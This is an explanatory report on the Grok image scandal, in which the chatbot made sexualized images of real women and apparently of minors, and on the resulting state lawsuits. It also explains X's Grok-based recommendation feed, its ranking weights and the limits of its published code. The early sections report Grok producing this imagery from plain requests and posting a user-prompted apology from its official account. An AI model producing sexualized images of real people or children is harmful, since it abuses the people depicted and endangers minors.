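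Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits under consumer protection law on November 23, 2026. In *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Silverman (2026) reports that Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety and releasing it without adequate testing or filters. The state also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X to the national clearinghouse, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This increase is limited evidence against Grok, because the reports cover more than Grok's images and better detection would also raise the number.

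New Mexico sued Elon Musk and xAI on December 1. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), an Anadolu Agency report whose headline mistakenly says "Mexico", says the state claims they ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. New Mexico wants a permanent injunction, the surrender of profits and $5,000 for each willful violation. The 83-page complaint also names SpaceX, according to Willis's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the three states' allegations.

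### The company's defense

When British ministers raised the possibility of banning X in January, Musk accused them of wanting "any excuse for censorship". The argument has some force against a ban on the whole network, which would also block much lawful speech. It is a weak defense of the edited photographs, and the company does not use it as one. In its November statement, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X.

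The company mainly blames users for the images themselves. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a user it accused of creating child sexual abuse material. Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, called the suit one of the first of its kind. In the November statement quoted by Silverman, the company blamed people who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

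That may be true of some of the worst material, but it cannot explain the large number of images on X. AI Forensics found that users could get them with plain requests, without circumventing anything. The sharp fall in such images by mid-January also suggests that X could have prevented many of them earlier, though the limit to subscribers may have changed who was making requests and what they asked for.

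The company can be at fault even when users are too. European platform law generally assumes that users supply harmful content and that the platform must remove it once notified. AI Forensics argues that this fits Grok badly because Grok produces the content, and the same owner controls both the chatbot and the network that publishes it. The American states avoid part of the problem by suing over how the companies designed Grok and what they told consumers about its safeguards.

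Musk also said on January 14 that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero". Most complaints at the time were about images of children in minimal clothing, which xAI's policy against sexualizing children appeared to forbid. Even if his denial was accurate, it did not answer those complaints.

### What the model did and what X added

Grok also made such images on its separate website and app, outside any public thread, and switching off the @grok account on X would not have stopped that. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, some of which appeared to show minors. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a similar finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, about sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

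X gave the images an audience that included the people in them. Bobek and colleagues found that a typical Grok reply gets few views. But when the reply is an undressed picture of a woman under her own photograph, those few viewers may be her friends, colleagues or followers. She cannot prevent this by not using Grok. Stancil was in the same position in July 2025. The personal setting that the attorneys general requested would help if it also covered photographs of the user that other people had posted.

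The replies also come from an official account, which makes it hard to tell company statements from chatbot output. In late December, @grok posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls. A user had asked the chatbot to write it, so it was no more a company statement than any other reply. Meanwhile, xAI's press office was answering journalists with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

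Finally, Grok's replies go public without anyone reading them first, so its digression about South Africa could appear in thread after thread before xAI intervened. Human reviewers could not have kept up with the images, which appeared at an average of about 340 a minute in early January, so any check would have to be automatic. xAI now says its software screens every image request before Grok acts on it, and then screens the resulting image. The company had announced a similar block for hate speech in July 2025, almost six months before the surge in images.

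## The recommendation feed built on Grok's architecture

X's default timeline, the For You feed, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. A change to this feed alters what nearly everyone on X sees, whereas few people see a typical public reply by Grok.

In October 2025, Musk announced that Grok would take over choosing posts for X's feed. According to TBPN Digest's *X overhauls recommendation algorithm* (2025), he said it would read every post and video, match them with users and replace the existing system within four to six weeks. Users would be able to change their feeds by asking Grok. Musk presented the plan as a way to help new and small accounts, whose good posts often went unseen.

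X published code for a new feed on January 20, 2026. Ten days earlier, Musk had promised to release all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to update it every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found no advertising code in the release. A major update followed on May 15, almost four months later, and a much larger one on August 13. The published system uses Grok's architecture, but it chooses posts mostly by predicting what users will do, which differs from what Musk had described.

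### From millions of posts to one feed

According to the code's introductory README file (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. Two systems then propose posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches for posts from other accounts.

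Phoenix searches with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and posts. One neural network turns the user's history into an embedding, and another turns each post into one. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total means the post resembles what the user has responded to before, and the posts with the highest totals go to the next stage.

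Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Phoenix ranks the rest. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take actions such as liking it, replying, reposting it, reporting it, or following or blocking its author. The README lists 15 such actions, and dicemanorama (2026), a guide to the May code, counts 19. After the ranking, a final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

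Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates in its batch. Later steps do compare posts. For example, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed.

### How predictions become a rank

X multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The weights in this example are invented.

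| Action | Invented weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Block the author | −50 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

Post A scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. Post B scores 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.09 and ranks higher. The user is five times as likely to reply to post A, but the risk of a block cancels out what replies add to its score.

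X withheld the real weights until August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on that release, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote, and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. With the real weights, post A would score about 0.013 and post B about 0.044, so post B would still rank higher.

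The weights apply to the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to the number of likes and reports a post has received. X added a note explaining this the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes because the weight for a report, 234, is 468 times the weight for a like, 0.5. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At that ratio, the risk of a report typically subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds. A group also can't easily bury a post by reporting it together, because X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed.

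The ranking formula also favored replies in 2023, when the company first published some of its code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites weights that made a reply worth 27 reposts, compared with five now, and a like worth half a repost, the same as now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already updated its file once since publishing it.

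X states in the README that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules that programmers write themselves), but the August code still has many such rules. For instance, X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75 and can lift a recent post by an author with few followers to around 15th place in the feed. It also finds some posts with SimClusters, a component of the 2023 system. More importantly, people still choose the weights. Phoenix estimates how likely a user is to reply, but someone at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

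### Grok's architecture without the chatbot

Phoenix is a separate model from the chatbot, though X adapted its code from Grok-1, an early Grok language model that xAI had released publicly. Both Phoenix and Grok-1 are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and learns which parts of it matter for a prediction. A chatbot's model processes text and predicts what comes next, while Phoenix processes a user's past actions and a set of candidate posts to predict what the user will do.

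Phoenix therefore learns from engagement and isn't trained to judge whether a post is true or worth reading. It has no system prompt, so the prompt edits that caused Grok's inflammatory posts in May and July 2025 would not have changed its scores.

Other models in the pipeline do read posts. The May release included Grox, a service that X says detects spam, categorizes posts and enforces X's policies. According to dicemanorama, Grox uses Grok models that can process text and images, and it labels every new post before the post can be ranked. BestHub's *Inside X’s New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline* lists Grox's outputs as including a quality score and a "slop score" for how AI-generated a post seems.

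This is the closest X has come to Musk's promise that Grok would read everything. The labels can have large effects. If a post is labeled as spam, X may stop recommending it to strangers while still showing it to the author's followers. The effect of the quality and slop scores is less clear. Neither is among the predicted actions in the formula, so they would have to affect the feed in some other way.

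X may use a model other than Grok to read some replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blog post by Clayton Bax, examines the August code for catching coordinated spam in replies. The code refers to Gemma, Google's family of open models, though Bax cautions that this does not establish which model X runs. The model only flags suspected spam. Fixed rules then confirm or reject each flag, and X sets the ranking score of a confirmed spam reply to zero.

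The reply-spam check skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so it doesn't protect small accounts. It also excludes Grok's own replies. There is a reasonable case for that, since Grok normally replies because someone asked, but Grok is one of the most prolific repliers on X.

### What outsiders can learn from the code

"Weights" can mean two things here. The scoring weights are the short list of numbers that X multiplies by Phoenix's predictions. A neural network's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, which the table calls trained parameters.

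| | January 20 | May 15 | August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring weights | No | No | Yes |
| Trained parameters of Phoenix | No | Small model only | Small model only |
| Users' data for training | No | No | No, but synthetic data |
| Code for labeling posts | No | Yes | Yes, without the prompts |
| Advertising code | No | Placement in the feed | Placement, but not the auction |

The small model is a file of about 3 gigabytes with two transformer layers. Outsiders can run it to see how the process works, but X uses a larger model in the live feed, so the small one does not show how X would rank a particular post for a particular person.

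Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. His claim had some basis, since the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the filters. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) acknowledges that no other major social network publishes parts of its recommendation code.

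John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the earlier code was "redacted" and offered only a pretense of transparency. He worried that people would think they could use it to audit X. The August release weakens the complaint about missing weights, but much of the other criticism still applies. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous checklist, notes that X left out Phoenix's live parameters, how it builds each user's history, and several of the cutoffs used to rate the severity of violations. X also withheld the prompts for Grox, explaining in the code that publishing them would make the system easier to game. That is a fair concern with spam, but without the prompts, outsiders can't see what X tells a model to look for.

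Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues that the new design is harder to inspect than the old one. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he points out that the earlier code openly singled out Musk's posts and measured Republican and Democratic posts separately. Phoenix has no such lines. It learns to show posts that get many reactions, and Wiedemann expects this to favor right-wing populists, whose insults and disinformation draw quick responses. On this view, the model can learn a political slant from users' anger without Musk ordering one.

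He is right that nobody can find a learned bias by reading the code, but the contrast with 2023 is less sharp than he suggests. Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023) reported that the old system also relied on machine learning models that the company had not explained, and the code described the labels for Musk and the parties as being for metrics only. None of this shows whether Phoenix favors the right. Anger can bring replies, which raise a post's score, but it can also bring blocks and reports, which lower it. Only tests of the feed's output can show which effect is larger.

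In July 2026, Musk promised that independent reviewers would check whether the live system matched the public code. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported on July 25 that X had named no auditor and described no procedure. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Bax read the August code and concluded that nobody outside X could verify that it matched the live system. Outsiders also cannot verify that Grok's published prompts match the ones in use.

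### Complaints about reach

Users have long complained that X hides their posts without telling them, and the new system did not end the problem. In July 2026, X began giving more prominence to posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, remarked that the change should not have been necessary. In the same week, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault that may have shown people too many posts from accounts they did not follow, so users who thought they were seeing too few posts from friends may well have been right.

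X introduced Under the Hood with the August release. The tool lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts over the past month. Such labels could explain why an author still gets likes from regular followers but hardly any new readers. The summary covers only labels, but a post can also rank low because Phoenix predicts that few people will respond. Bax writes in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* that the spam code can also demote replies from certain accounts without applying the label that the tool would show.

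X continues to change which posts it rewards. In October 2026, Musk said that new models would better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain. Time spent on a post was already one of the 15 predicted actions, so the new models would improve an existing signal. The change could help long, careful posts that people read without replying, although people also linger on posts that upset them.

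### Evidence on what the feed amplifies

404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* describes a study in which researchers asked people about their values and politics, then looked at the posts on their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed generally reflected their stated values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. One likely reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them, and the system treats a reply as a sign of interest.

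That fits Wiedemann's argument about engagement, but it does not show what the switch to Phoenix changed. The 2023 system also rewarded replies, and weighted them more heavily relative to reposts. To isolate the new model's effect, researchers would have to compare similar users' feeds before and after the switch, or have X randomly assign users to the two systems.

### European scrutiny

The European Commission began investigating X's recommendation systems in December 2023. In January 2026, when it opened its case over Grok's sexualized images, it extended the earlier investigation to cover the switch to a Grok-based feed. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks. *Elon Musk Says X Algorithm Open-Source from Next Week* (techbird365, 2026) suggests that this kind of pressure explains why X published its code, but Musk had already released ranking code in 2023, before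 the investigation began.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to explain the main parameters of its recommendations in plain language, and to give users reasons when it restricts the visibility of their posts. Bax reads neither duty as requiring X to publish source code, prompts or trained parameters. On that reading, X can withhold the prompts without breaking those rules. Publishing all 370,523 lines of the August release would not exempt X from explaining to a user why it demoted a post. The Act also provides for researchers' access to platform data, which could let them study what the live feed shows people.
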